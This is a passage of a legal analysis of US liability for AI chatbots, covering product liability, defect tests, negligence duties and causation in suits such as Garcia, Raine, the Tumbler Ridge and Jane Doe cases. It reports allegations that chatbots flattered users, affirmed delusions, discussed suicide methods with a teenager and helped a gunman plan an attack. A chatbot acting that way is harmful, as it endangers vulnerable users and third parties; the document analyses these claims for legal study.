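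A contested case about one such feature would do the most to settle how unfairness applies to design, particularly if the company had tested an alternative. The court would have to decide whether a statistical increase in harm is enough, and which of the system's benefits to weigh against that harm. The FTC's chatbot study could provide some of the evidence sooner if the agency publishes what the companies' own tests found.

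## Product liability: is an AI system a product, and when is it defective?

Under strict product liability, a person harmed by a chatbot would not have to prove carelessness, but a court would have to accept that the chatbot is a product and that it is defective. In early rulings on chatbots and social media, trial judges have disagreed about whether they are products. A jury's 2025 verdict about a Tesla is the closest thing to an answer on when an AI system is defective.

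Product liability generally covers bodily injury and damage to property other than the product itself. Courts leave purely financial losses to contract law and other claims, so the travel firm's customer could not use product liability to recover the price of a ticket to the wrong Portland. The leading AI cases are therefore about deaths and psychological breakdowns.

### Product or service

*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article in a Minnesota law journal, notes that courts have typically treated software as a service rather than a product. One reason is that product liability developed around physical goods. Another is that judges don't want to make authors and publishers strictly liable for ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia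 of mushrooms. But the court accepted that aeronautical charts can be products, because a pilot uses a chart much like a compass, and it suggested that software that fails to do its job might be one too. A chatbot can resemble either the encyclopedia or the chart, depending on what someone asks it.

The main ruling on chatbots came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had allegedly become obsessed with characters on the company's chatbot app, died by suicide. On May 21, 2025, Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, refused to dismiss the claim that the app's design was defective. Conway held that the app was a product "so far as" Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability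 Law*).

Conway's ruling is narrower than some accounts suggest, because she treated the app as a product only for the design claims. She noted that the complaint also attacked the chatbot's messages, including sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, write instead that the claims targeted how the chatbot was built and operated, not individual messages. Conway added that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". This reasoning could easily undo her distinction between design and content, since almost any harmful sentence from a chatbot is possible only because of how someone designed the software.

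No higher court reviewed the ruling. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that in July 2025 Conway refused to certify it for an early appeal. In January 2026 Character Technologies and its co-defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No court decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused the boy's death.

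A California judge had earlier reached a different result for social media. In Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl considered claims that Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube had harmed children through features such as tailored feeds and weak age checks. She ruled on a demurrer that the platforms were not products and dismissed the strict liability claims, but she let a negligence claim proceed. A month later, a federal judge handling similar suits in California examined whether each challenged function was a product instead of classifying whole platforms, according to National Law Review.

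Kuhl's ruling did not prevent a trial, and in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed a young user. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which discusses the verdict, argues that California should now treat such features as products. The verdict suggests that plaintiffs can win without that change, but product status would still help them because they would not have to prove carelessness and could also sue other companies in the supply chain.

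Examining features one at a time seems the best of these approaches, but it is harder to apply to chatbots than to social media. A platform's users write most of the posts and the company builds the feed, so a judge can separate the content from the design. A chatbot's developer is responsible for both the app and the tendencies of the model that generates the text. Age checks, stored memories and limits on session length are clearly design features. A single remark about the meaning of life looks like expression. Flattery is harder to classify because it consists of words but is also a tendency that the developer can measure and adjust across millions of conversations on any subject. A court could reasonably treat that tendency as design while refusing to hold the developer strictly liable for a particular opinion in the chatbot's output.

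### The ChatGPT cases in San Francisco

The next important ruling will probably come from the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431), a group of California suits. San Francisco County Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated February 3, combined twelve suits from several counties so that one judge could manage them. OpenAI supported coordination. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, opposed it, perhaps because it paused their case, which was the oldest.

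The first eight suits concerned five people who had died and three who were still alive. Only two of the eight involved minors, aged 16 and 17 (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). About two dozen suits were pending in July, when the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). There were 33 by December 1, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026). One of the newer plaintiffs is the father of a 15-year-old in Lebanon. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents him, also filed suits in October for two adults who say ChatGPT drove them into psychosis.

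The original petition attacks five features of ChatGPT:

- a memory that stores intimate details about the user
- human-like mannerisms that suggest empathy
- flattery that mirrors and affirms the user's emotions
- persistent efforts to prolong the conversation
- constant availability, which can displace human relationships

Of these, constant availability is the least convincing as a defect. A crisis line is also open all night, which nobody would call a flaw. Constant availability could still contribute to harm when combined with the others.

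In *Raine*, the plaintiffs base a design claim on a chatbot's conversations with a user. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed for the family, alleges that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and came to treat it as his closest confidant. ChatGPT allegedly discussed suicide methods with him, urged him to keep his plans from his family and offered to draft a note. The complaint includes strict liability and negligence claims, each for defective design and failure to warn, and a claim under California's unfair competition law.

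The most important allegations concern OpenAI's instructions to its model. The complaint alleges that when ChatGPT launched in 2022, it refused outright to discuss self-harm. On May 8, 2024, five days before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly replaced that rule with an instruction to give users space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation", while still telling the model not to encourage self-harm. In February 2025 it allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care in risky situations. If the documents support this account, the Raines can point to a decision that identifiable people made on a particular date, which is much easier to present as a design choice than the chatbot's harmful replies alone.

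OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its court filings, and if the judge agreed, product liability would not apply to it. The company also denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts going back several years, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also argues that he misused the platform, according to Kang's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (2025).

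The misuse defence looks weaker than the argument about causation. A maker generally has to allow for misuse that it can foresee, as a chair maker must expect people to stand on chairs. OpenAI would struggle to argue that it could not foresee a distressed teenager confiding in a chatbot if it had written instructions for that situation. Misuse could still reduce the damages, because California juries can divide responsibility between the parties.

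So far the court has dealt only with how the cases are organised. The latest ruling to attract notice came in August 2026, when Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). In early December the parties were still arguing about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

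### Two tests for a defective design

Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it in an intended or foreseeable way. The maker's reasons for choosing the design don't matter. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Courts usually judge this by comparing the product with a reasonable alternative design, meaning a version that the maker could have sold at acceptable cost and that would have reduced the danger without spoiling the product.

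States combine these tests differently. Many follow a 1998 restatement of product liability law by the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges, which requires the plaintiff to show a reasonable alternative design. Florida's supreme court declined to impose that requirement in 2015 and kept the consumer-expectation test. California has let plaintiffs use either test since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Under its version of risk-utility, once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This gives the families a strong reason to want ChatGPT classed as a product, because in an ordinary negligence claim they would have to prove that OpenAI acted unreasonably.

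In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), however, California's supreme court limited the consumer-expectation test to cases in which people know from everyday experience how safe a product should be. Jurors know without an expert that a parked car should not explode, but they may have no clear idea of how safe a car's frame should be in an unusual collision, so that question falls under the risk-utility test.

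### Should the chatbot have ended the conversation?

Suppose a plaintiff argues that a chatbot was defective because it did not end conversations in which a user talked about self-harm.

Under the consumer-expectation test, useful evidence would include what the company told parents, the age rating it chose, surveys of ordinary users and how earlier versions behaved. People who had seen ChatGPT refuse such requests for over a year might reasonably expect it to keep refusing. Jurors could probably decide from everyday experience that a homework helper should not give a child information about suicide methods. They are less likely to share an expectation about whether it should end the conversation, listen or call someone. The test is also awkward for a new technology because, as news of harmful chatbots spreads, people expect less of them and the same design becomes easier to defend.

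Applying the risk-utility test requires numbers. Suppose the user is at risk in 1,000 of a million conversations, and a detector catches 95% of those users but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will correctly flag 950 people and wrongly flag 9,990, so a chatbot that ended every flagged conversation would cut off more than ten people who were not at risk for each person who was. Those wrongly cut off might include students writing about *Romeo and Juliet* or people grieving for a friend. Even for the 950, a sudden refusal could be worse than a sympathetic reply that led them to seek help.

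A plaintiff would therefore do better to propose a less drastic alternative. The chatbot could keep talking, withhold information about methods and suggest a crisis line, and end the conversation or alert a parent only if the danger signs continued. The Raine complaint supports this argument by alleging that Adam's chats rose from a few dozen a day to more than 300, that messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold, and that OpenAI's own systems tracked his decline. A detector that considers weeks of messages should make far fewer mistakes than one that reacts to a single sentence. If OpenAI already had that information, it would also struggle to argue that the alternative was technically impossible.

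The plaintiff must still show that the alternative design would have been safer overall. ChatGPT's earlier refusal rule proves that another design was feasible. But comparing results before and after May 2024 would not isolate the rule's effect, because OpenAI changed the rule and released a new model in the same week. An expert could instead run simulated conversations on the same model with each set of instructions. This would show which instructions led to more dangerous replies, but not how real people would have reacted.

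OpenAI's claim that the chatbot referred Adam to help more than 100 times is also relevant to this comparison, because it suggests that the chatbot often recognised the danger. The company can use this to argue that the chatbot did not ignore Adam, while the family can argue that repeated warning signs should have led to something stronger than another referral.

### Warnings

In California, a manufacturer must warn of risks that it knew or could have known about from the best scientific knowledge available at the time. The plaintiff must also show that an adequate warning would have made a difference.

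A useful warning would have to be specific, for example by telling parents that long personal conversations can worsen a crisis and which signs to look for. The Lebanese father has said that his family was not worried about ChatGPT, which is good evidence that a warning could have changed what the parents did. He has also said that his son would not have used it had he known of a risk. That is harder to test, and a user who already trusts a chatbot over other people may ignore a warning.

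Under the 1998 restatement, a maker that could reasonably have designed a danger out of its product generally cannot leave it in place and warn people instead. This rule is sensible for chatbots because their most vulnerable users may be the least able to act on a warning.

### Suppliers of models

When a deployer builds a product on a licensed model, the developer resembles a component supplier. Under the usual rule, a component supplier is liable if the component is defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it into the finished product and the integration caused the defect. For example, a steel maker is liable if its steel cracks under normal weight, but not merely because someone used the steel in a badly designed ladder.

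Suppose a company builds a tutor for children on a general-purpose model and removes the model developer's safeguards. The tutor may be defective even though the model was not, so the claim should be against the company. If the model encourages self-harm in every product that uses it, despite normal safeguards, the model itself looks like a defective component, and its developer may be liable. The developer is also more likely to be liable if its engineers helped adapt the model for children.

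Garcia tried this argument against Google, alleging that it had contributed the technology behind Character Technologies' model and helped integrate it. Conway let the argument proceed. Tech Justice Law, which also worked on Garcia's case, says Conway allowed a separate claim that Google had knowingly assisted the company. The settlement ended both claims before anyone tested the evidence.

### Updates after release

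Courts traditionally judge a product as it was when it left the seller. A seller that later discovers a danger may have to warn buyers, but usually has no duty to recall or improve what it has already sold. That rule suits a ladder, and it also suits a model that people download and run on their own computers, because the developer can no longer change those copies.

A hosted chatbot is different, because the company supplies it afresh in every conversation and can change it overnight. A court could simply judge the version that the injured person was using. For Adam Raine, that would mean the chatbot as it stood in April 2025, including the instructions that OpenAI had allegedly changed since he began using it. No new doctrine about updates would be necessary. (The European Union's revised product liability directive deals with software and updates expressly.)

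Federal courts normally bar plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove that the earlier product was defective, since companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. California has a similar rule, but its supreme court held in 1974 that the rule does not apply to strict liability claims. If Schulman decides that ChatGPT is a product, the families may therefore be able to show the jury OpenAI's later safeguards, such as parental controls, as evidence that a safer design was possible.

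### The Tesla verdict

*Benavides v. Tesla* is the most useful jury decision so far on a design defect in partly automated technology. In 2019 a driver in Key Largo, Florida, was using Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the vehicle. The crash killed her and badly injured him.

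The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and should have monitored their attention better. Tesla blamed the driver, who admitted that he was distracted and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. On August 1, 2025, a federal jury in Miami found that the car's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to give adequate warnings. The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla.

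The jury set compensation at $129 million, and Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla was expected to appeal, and a reversal or a smaller award remains possible.

The verdict binds no other court, and nobody disputed that a car is a product. It is still relevant to chatbots because the plaintiffs did not need to explain why the software failed to stop for the parked vehicle. They challenged the safeguards around it, especially the decision to let drivers switch it on where it might fail. A family suing over a chatbot could challenge age checks, limits on long sessions or the response to repeated danger signs, without explaining why the model chose each word. The jury also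 held Tesla partly liable even though the driver was obviously careless, which should worry any AI company whose main defence is user misuse. But looking for a phone while the car steers is behaviour that road safety engineers have studied for decades, whereas chatbot developers have much less experience with psychological crises.

### Systems that fail only sometimes

A chatbot's dangerous answer should not count as a manufacturing defect merely because it departs from what the developer intended. A manufacturing defect, such as a crack in a bottle, makes the defective item different from the others. A chatbot may answer a question safely 999 times and dangerously once, but the user who received the dangerous answer had the same model as everyone else. Calling that answer a manufacturing defect would also make developers liable for every unintended harmful answer, however good the model.

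The harder objection is that nobody fully understands why a model produces a particular answer. National Law Review cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on this point, and suggests that the usual analysis of alternative designs may not fit chatbots because no specific piece of code produces a specific output.

A court can compare how often two versions of an AI system fail without knowing why they fail, much as regulators compare the side effects of two drugs. Suppose experts run 10,000 simulated crisis conversations, and the released version gives 40 dangerous replies while a version with an affordable extra filter gives 4. The original design then looks defective, and because the filter prevents 36 of the 40 failures, it probably would have prevented the one that injured the plaintiff. If the filter only reduced the failures to 30, it might still be worth adding, but it would prevent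 just a quarter of them. The plaintiff could then prove a defect and still lose, because the injury would probably have happened even with the filter.

The concept of a defect is therefore workable for an open-ended system if the plaintiff identifies a particular kind of failure, in a foreseeable use, that a reasonable alternative would have made rarer. Because every model sometimes goes wrong, calling a whole model defective on that basis means little.

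Hindsight is still a danger. After an injury, an expert can design a filter for that exact failure and make its omission look foolish, although the developer faced thousands of possible failures and could not have known which to address first. A fair comparison of the system with and without the filter would count anything the filter made worse and use test conversations that the expert did not choose to suit the case. Hindsight is much less of a concern for dangers that the company had already identified, as OpenAI allegedly had with self-harm.

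A decision by Schulman on whether ChatGPT is a product would be the first important step, but other trial judges could ignore it. The coordination order assigns appeals to California's First Appellate District, and a published opinion from that court would bind trial courts statewide unless another appellate district disagreed. To settle what counts as a defect, one of these cases would have to reach a jury with evidence comparing versions of the chatbot, and an appellate court would then need to decide which test the jury should have used.

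## Negligence: what care developers and deployers owe

A plaintiff who cannot persuade a court that a chatbot is a product can still sue in negligence, because the duty of care also covers services. No appellate court has yet decided what care an AI developer owes to people whom its users harm. The authority on AI consists of complaints, undecided motions and a temporary order, so older precedents and a March 2026 verdict about social media matter a great deal.

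### Protecting people from a user

People have a legal duty to avoid injuring others by their own conduct, but they rarely have to stop someone else from doing so. Someone who overhears a stranger planning an attack usually has no legal duty to call the police. This changes if the defendant has a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim, or if the defendant's own conduct made the attack more likely.

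The leading case on special relationships is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified. Campus police briefly detained the patient and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. California's supreme court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious threat of violence must take reasonable care to protect the likely victim. In 1980 the same court refused to extend this duty to a county that had released a youth who threatened to kill some unnamed child in his neighbourhood. California's legislature later limited therapists' liability to cases in which the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Texas's supreme court rejected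 the duty altogether in 1999.

It is doubtful that a chatbot company resembles a therapist, and much may depend on what the company knew. The pending suits against OpenAI differ widely on this point.

OpenAI probably has its best argument in the litigation over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The widow of a man who died there sued in May 2026, and an injured survivor filed a second suit in October. Martin (2026), in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, reported that according to state authorities ChatGPT had told the gunman when and where on campus he would find the most victims, and had advised him on guns and ammunition. In September OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the widow's suit. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT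 Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. No ruling on the motion was publicly known by early December.

In the Soelberg cases, the alleged danger came from the conversations themselves. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in a California state court, alleging that ChatGPT intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025). Soelberg's estate separately sued OpenAI in federal court.

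On April 13, 2026, the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss or pause the son's case. OpenAI had argued only that the case overlapped too much with the state one, so the ruling did not decide duty, breach or causation. Seeborg doubted that the state case would resolve every issue. His reason, quoted in The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, was that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused her son's suicide. The same conversations could therefore make OpenAI liable for one death and not the other.

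OpenAI allegedly knew more before the February 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which eight people died. Plaintiffs in the first seven suits allege that the company had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and did not tell the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). The province sued in September, alleging that OpenAI's leadership rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police (Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*).

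OpenAI replied in December that it does not have a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn", which applies when a patient seriously threatens "a readily identifiable person" (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026)). This is a fair account of California law, and the 1980 decision helps OpenAI if the shooter named nobody. The plaintiffs can answer that police, unlike a potential victim, could have acted without a name. A federal judge has ordered the release of the conversations with narrow redactions, and they may show how specific the threats were. The court may also have to decide whether California's law or British Columbia's applies.

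### The stalking victim's case

A woman suing as Jane Doe has the strongest facts on knowledge. Her complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), concerns a former boyfriend who, after months of heavy ChatGPT use, came to believe he had discovered a cure for sleep apnea. He also used ChatGPT to write dozens of mock-clinical reports about Doe. One gave him a "Final Integrity Score" of 96% and her 26%. He sent such reports to her family, friends and business contacts.

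In August 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons", and the company deactivated it. OpenAI rejected his appeal the same day, then restored the account the next day and apologised. He wrote to its safety team soon afterwards, linking to a report that named Doe. In November Doe reported him to OpenAI and asked it to ban him. The company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and, she says, did nothing more. Within weeks he was leaving her threatening voicemails. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with making bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

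Doe sued in April, when the man was about to leave custody. Four days later Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on May 6 and to give her lawyers his chat logs. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) adds that OpenAI said it had already suspended the account on April 8, when it first learned of the situation. That is hard to reconcile with the November email, if the email is genuine. The order required little of a company that had already acted, and a temporary order does not decide whether OpenAI owed Doe a duty. Doe had not seen the logs when she sued, and based her account of them on what the man had sent her.

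Doe's main theory is negligent entrustment, which applies when someone supplies a thing to a person they know, or should know, is likely to use it dangerously. The standard example is lending a car to a drunk friend. The theory suits the decision to restore the account, because OpenAI controlled access and a person there apparently made the choice. Doe would have to persuade a court that access to a chatbot is enough like a car, though she would not have to show that the company resembled a therapist. She may also have trouble recovering damages for the kind of harm she suffered, since negligence law compensates emotional distress without physical injury only in limited circumstances.

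### Making the danger worse

The other plaintiffs can also avoid the comparison with therapists by arguing that OpenAI helped to create the danger. California's supreme court accepted such an argument in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). A Los Angeles radio station had offered cash to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers racing to reach the disc jockey forced another motorist off the road, killing him. The court held that the station owed the motorist a duty of care, even though it had no relationship with him and the teenagers did the driving.

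A chatbot that persuades a man that his mother is spying on him seems close to this, perhaps closer than a radio contest, because it addresses one person and responds to what he believes. A chatbot that tells someone when a campus is busy adds much less to the danger. Florida's courts take a similar approach to California's, asking whether the defendant's conduct created a foreseeable "zone of risk". Judge Conway let Garcia's negligence claim against Character Technologies proceed alongside the product claims.

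Duties to report users are harder to justify than duties not to encourage them. Suppose a company's software flags 20,000 accounts a year and 20 of them belong to people who will commit serious violence. If the company reported every flag, police would receive 999 reports about harmless people for each dangerous one, and many users would stop confiding in chatbots. A sensible rule would require the company to have a trained person read flagged conversations and to act when that person finds a serious threat. Under that rule, OpenAI would have a weaker defence where its own staff recommended calling the police.

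### How much care is reasonable

The best-known test of reasonable care is the formula Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947 in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, after a barge broke loose in New York harbour while the man in charge of it was ashore. Under it, omitting a precaution is careless if its burden, *B*, is less than *P × L*, the probability of the accident times the loss. Mukherjee and Chang would apply this formula to a system's own risk estimates.

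Few precautions remove a risk completely, so the useful comparison is between a precaution's cost and the expected loss it prevents. Suppose a system has a 60% chance of causing a $10 million loss, and a $3 million safeguard would cut that chance to 20%. The expected loss would fall from $6 million to $2 million. The safeguard would prevent $4 million in expected loss for $3 million, so reasonable care requires it. A second $3 million safeguard that cut the chance from 20% to 5% would prevent only $1.5 million in expected loss, so a company could reasonably leave it out.

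The formula counts losses to everyone, including people who never used the product. The burden includes money, lost privacy and the trouble caused to users whom the company suspends by mistake. If reading each of those 20,000 flagged accounts cost $200, the programme would cost $4 million. US agencies value a life at more than $10 million when they assess safety rules, so the programme would be worthwhile if it prevented even one death a year, unless the harm to privacy were very large. Doe's case looks easier still, because keeping one account closed while someone investigated her report would have cost OpenAI a subscription fee, and would have caused the user some inconvenience if the report proved false.

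Juries seldom do this arithmetic. Judges usually ask them what a reasonably careful person would have done, and the probabilities for a new AI system may be little better than guesses. The formula is still useful because it makes the plaintiff name a precaution and the company explain why it was not worth taking.

### Custom, company policies and published standards

Industry practice is evidence of reasonable care, but it does not settle the question. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned them about. Few tugs carried reliable radios at the time, but Hand held the owners responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could not defend itself simply by showing that rival developers also did not report threatening users. If a rival did report them, that would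 be good evidence that reporting was practicable.

Doe relies heavily on OpenAI's usage policies, which banned harassment and the profiling of people by their behaviour. The policies restrict users and contain no commitments to outsiders, but they do show that OpenAI had anticipated this kind of misuse. Courts generally let juries consider a company's internal rules but do not treat every breach as negligence, since doing so would let a company protect itself by writing weaker rules. The sudden reversal on the man's account may be more damaging than the policies, because a jury would want to know what the reviewer saw on the second day that had not been there on the first.

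Published standards work in a similar way. NIST, the US standards agency, has a voluntary framework for identifying, measuring and responding to AI risks. A plaintiff could use it against a company that did no risk assessment, but it is much less helpful for deciding whether a particular chatbot needed a particular filter.

### Developers and deployers

Developers and deployers owe the same general duty, but reasonable care requires different things of them because they know and control different things. A developer decides how to train and test the model, which safeguards to include, and what to tell business customers about its weaknesses. If it also manages user accounts, it can see warning signs and cut off access, but when another company runs the service, the developer may never see users' conversations.

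A school might give its pupils an AI tutor built on a licensed model. The school cannot retrain the model, but it knows that the users are children. It can choose a more suitable product, turn on restrictions, supervise the pupils and respond when a parent complains. It may reasonably rely on the developer's test results until it has reason to doubt them. The school would be the careless party if it used the model despite the developer's warning that it was unsuitable for young children. If the developer hid poor test results, the fault would be mainly the developer's, though the school could also be negligent if it then ignored complaints.

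The failures that the FTC alleged against Rite Aid would support a negligence claim equally well. A deployer that does not test a system, train its staff or record mistakes has neglected precautions it could take without knowing how the model works.

### Causation and the verdict against Meta and YouTube

To decide causation, California juries ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The conduct does not have to be the only cause, but it is not normally a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

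The March 2026 verdict is the best recent test of how a jury applies this to software design. The plaintiff, a young woman, had begun using YouTube at about six and Instagram at about nine. She said her depression and anxiety were caused by features that kept her on the apps. Meta, which owns Instagram, blamed a difficult home life. The Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube were negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in her harm. It awarded $3 million in compensation, 70% of it against Meta, and $3 million in punitive damages. Snap and TikTok had settled before the trial, which was the first in a series of test cases. The parallel federal litigation involves thousands of claims, according to *California cases to watch in 2026*, a preview by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

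The verdict suggests jurors will accept that a design can contribute to psychological harm over many years, even when the plaintiff had other troubles. That should encourage the families suing over chatbots. But nobody in that case had killed anyone, whereas in the chatbot suits a deliberate act often came between the company's conduct and the death.

Doe's case shows that a court may have to match each failure closely to the harm it caused. By the time she contacted OpenAI, the man had been using ChatGPT against her for seven months, so the company's inaction after her report cannot have caused the earlier harassment. If the company had acted, he could have opened another account or used a rival chatbot. Several of the later threats were voicemails, which required no software. But on December 31 he used ChatGPT to encode a death threat that he sent to Doe and her family, and she can argue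 that the company's apology strengthened his belief that he was right.

OpenAI can make a causation argument from the Tumbler Ridge conversations too. It says that ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The refusals suggest that the safeguards often worked and that the shooter was determined to go ahead regardless, but also that the company had many opportunities to notice the danger.

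### When a crime or suicide breaks the chain

An independent and unforeseeable later act can relieve an earlier wrongdoer of responsibility. Deliberate crimes once did so almost automatically. Courts now generally hold the first wrongdoer liable if the risk of such a crime was what made its conduct careless. A hotel that gives a stranger the key to a guest's room cannot escape liability by arguing that the stranger chose to rob the guest. If OpenAI was careless because it restored access for a man likely to threaten someone, his threats do not relieve it of responsibility.

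Courts have applied a stricter rule to suicide. In 1960 a California appeals court held that suicide breaks the chain of causation in an ordinary negligence case if the person understood the act and was able to resist the impulse. Jails and psychiatric hospitals, however, take on a duty to prevent suicide by people in their custody or treatment. In 1988 the state's supreme court refused to impose that duty on a church whose pastors had counselled a suicidal young man, since they were not professional therapists. OpenAI will presumably cite that decision in *Raine* and the coordinated cases. The decision is a good precedent against a duty to rescue a user, but a poor one if ChatGPT encouraged the suicide, because the families would then be complaining about what the company's system did to the user.

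### The kind of harm or the exact behaviour

Whether an injury was foreseeable depends on how precisely one describes it. Everyone can foresee that a general chatbot will harm somebody somehow, so a description that broad would make a developer liable for almost anything. A developer would almost never be liable if the injury had to be described as specifically as Soelberg killing his mother that August, which nobody could have foreseen.

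Courts usually require only the general kind of harm to be foreseeable. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), a man was trapped in a roadside telephone booth when the door jammed as a car came towards him. The driver was allegedly drunk, but California's supreme court let a jury decide the case because a car might leave the road for many reasons. Florida's supreme court held in 1992 that duty depends on whether the conduct created a general zone of risk, while causation requires a closer look at how the particular injury happened.

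Negligence liability is limited to the kinds of harm that made the conduct careless. If someone carelessly gives a child a loaded gun and the child drops it on a friend's foot, the broken toe is not that kind of harm. Doe's case raises this difficulty because the man wrote obsessively about breathing and fetal suffocation, which a filter designed to detect weapons might well have misread. If so, the August flag was a false alarm about weapons, triggered by a man who was dangerous for another reason, and it would be weak evidence that OpenAI should have expected stalking. Doe's own report in November avoids this problem because it described the same harm that then continued.

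For open-ended systems, the best description is probably the one a careful company would use when choosing a precaution. "A chatbot that affirms paranoid beliefs may lead a user to attack someone who features in them" is specific enough to test for and general enough to cover people the company has never heard of. On that description, Adams's estate has some evidence. According to Doe's complaint, OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, months before the killing. But OpenAI did not publicly admit until that August that the model had fallen short in recognising delusion, so the estate will need internal records to show what the company knew earlier. A suit over a "personalized plan" that ChatGPT allegedly made for a North Carolina woman to murder her husband (Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*) should be simpler on this point, because help with a planned killing is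 among the first misuses any developer would consider.

The approach is harder to apply when no user wanted the harmful act, as with the break-in at Hugging Face. A developer might foresee unauthorised access in general but not the method or the target. *Bigbee* suggests that foreseeing the general risk could be enough, but it concerned a familiar danger from cars, which behave in fewer ways than AI agents do.

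Rulings on OpenAI's motions in the Florida State and Tumbler Ridge suits would be the first real guidance on duty, although they would still be trial judges' predictions of state law. A federal appeals court could ask California's supreme court whether a developer that has reviewed a user's threats has any duty to protect the potential victims, and the state court's answer would settle the question in California. Deciding breach and causation would take a trial, with the complete chat logs and the company's records of who saw the warnings and what they decided.

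## Promises, purchases and decisions made by AI agents

When an AI agent makes a promise or places an order, the parties usually argue first about whose promise or order it was. How careful the company was, which is central to negligence, may not matter. Courts have mostly treated the software as a tool of the business that uses it. Responsibility is less clear when a supplier's software makes choices for its customers, or when a user's AI agent visits a website whose owner objects. The legal authority consists of statutes, a Singapore appeal, a Canadian small claims decision and two unfinished federal cases in California, one of which has produced an appellate ruling.

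### Software as a tool

The Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006) is the American Law Institute's summary of agency law, and US courts often follow it. Under section 1.04, only a "person" can be a principal or a legal agent. A person is an individual, an organisation or another entity that can hold rights and owe obligations. The commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. If the program malfunctions, even in a way that nobody anticipated, the user is in the same position as if any other equipment had failed.

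Treating an AI system as a tool puts businesses at a disadvantage in contract disputes. A business can sometimes argue that an employee had no authority to make a promise, but it can't argue this about a tool, so the tool's output looks like the business's own message. In tort, the same rule can help the business, because an employer's liability for its employees' torts does not extend to software. The injured person must instead show that the business itself was careless or that a product was defective.

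### The chatbot's promise

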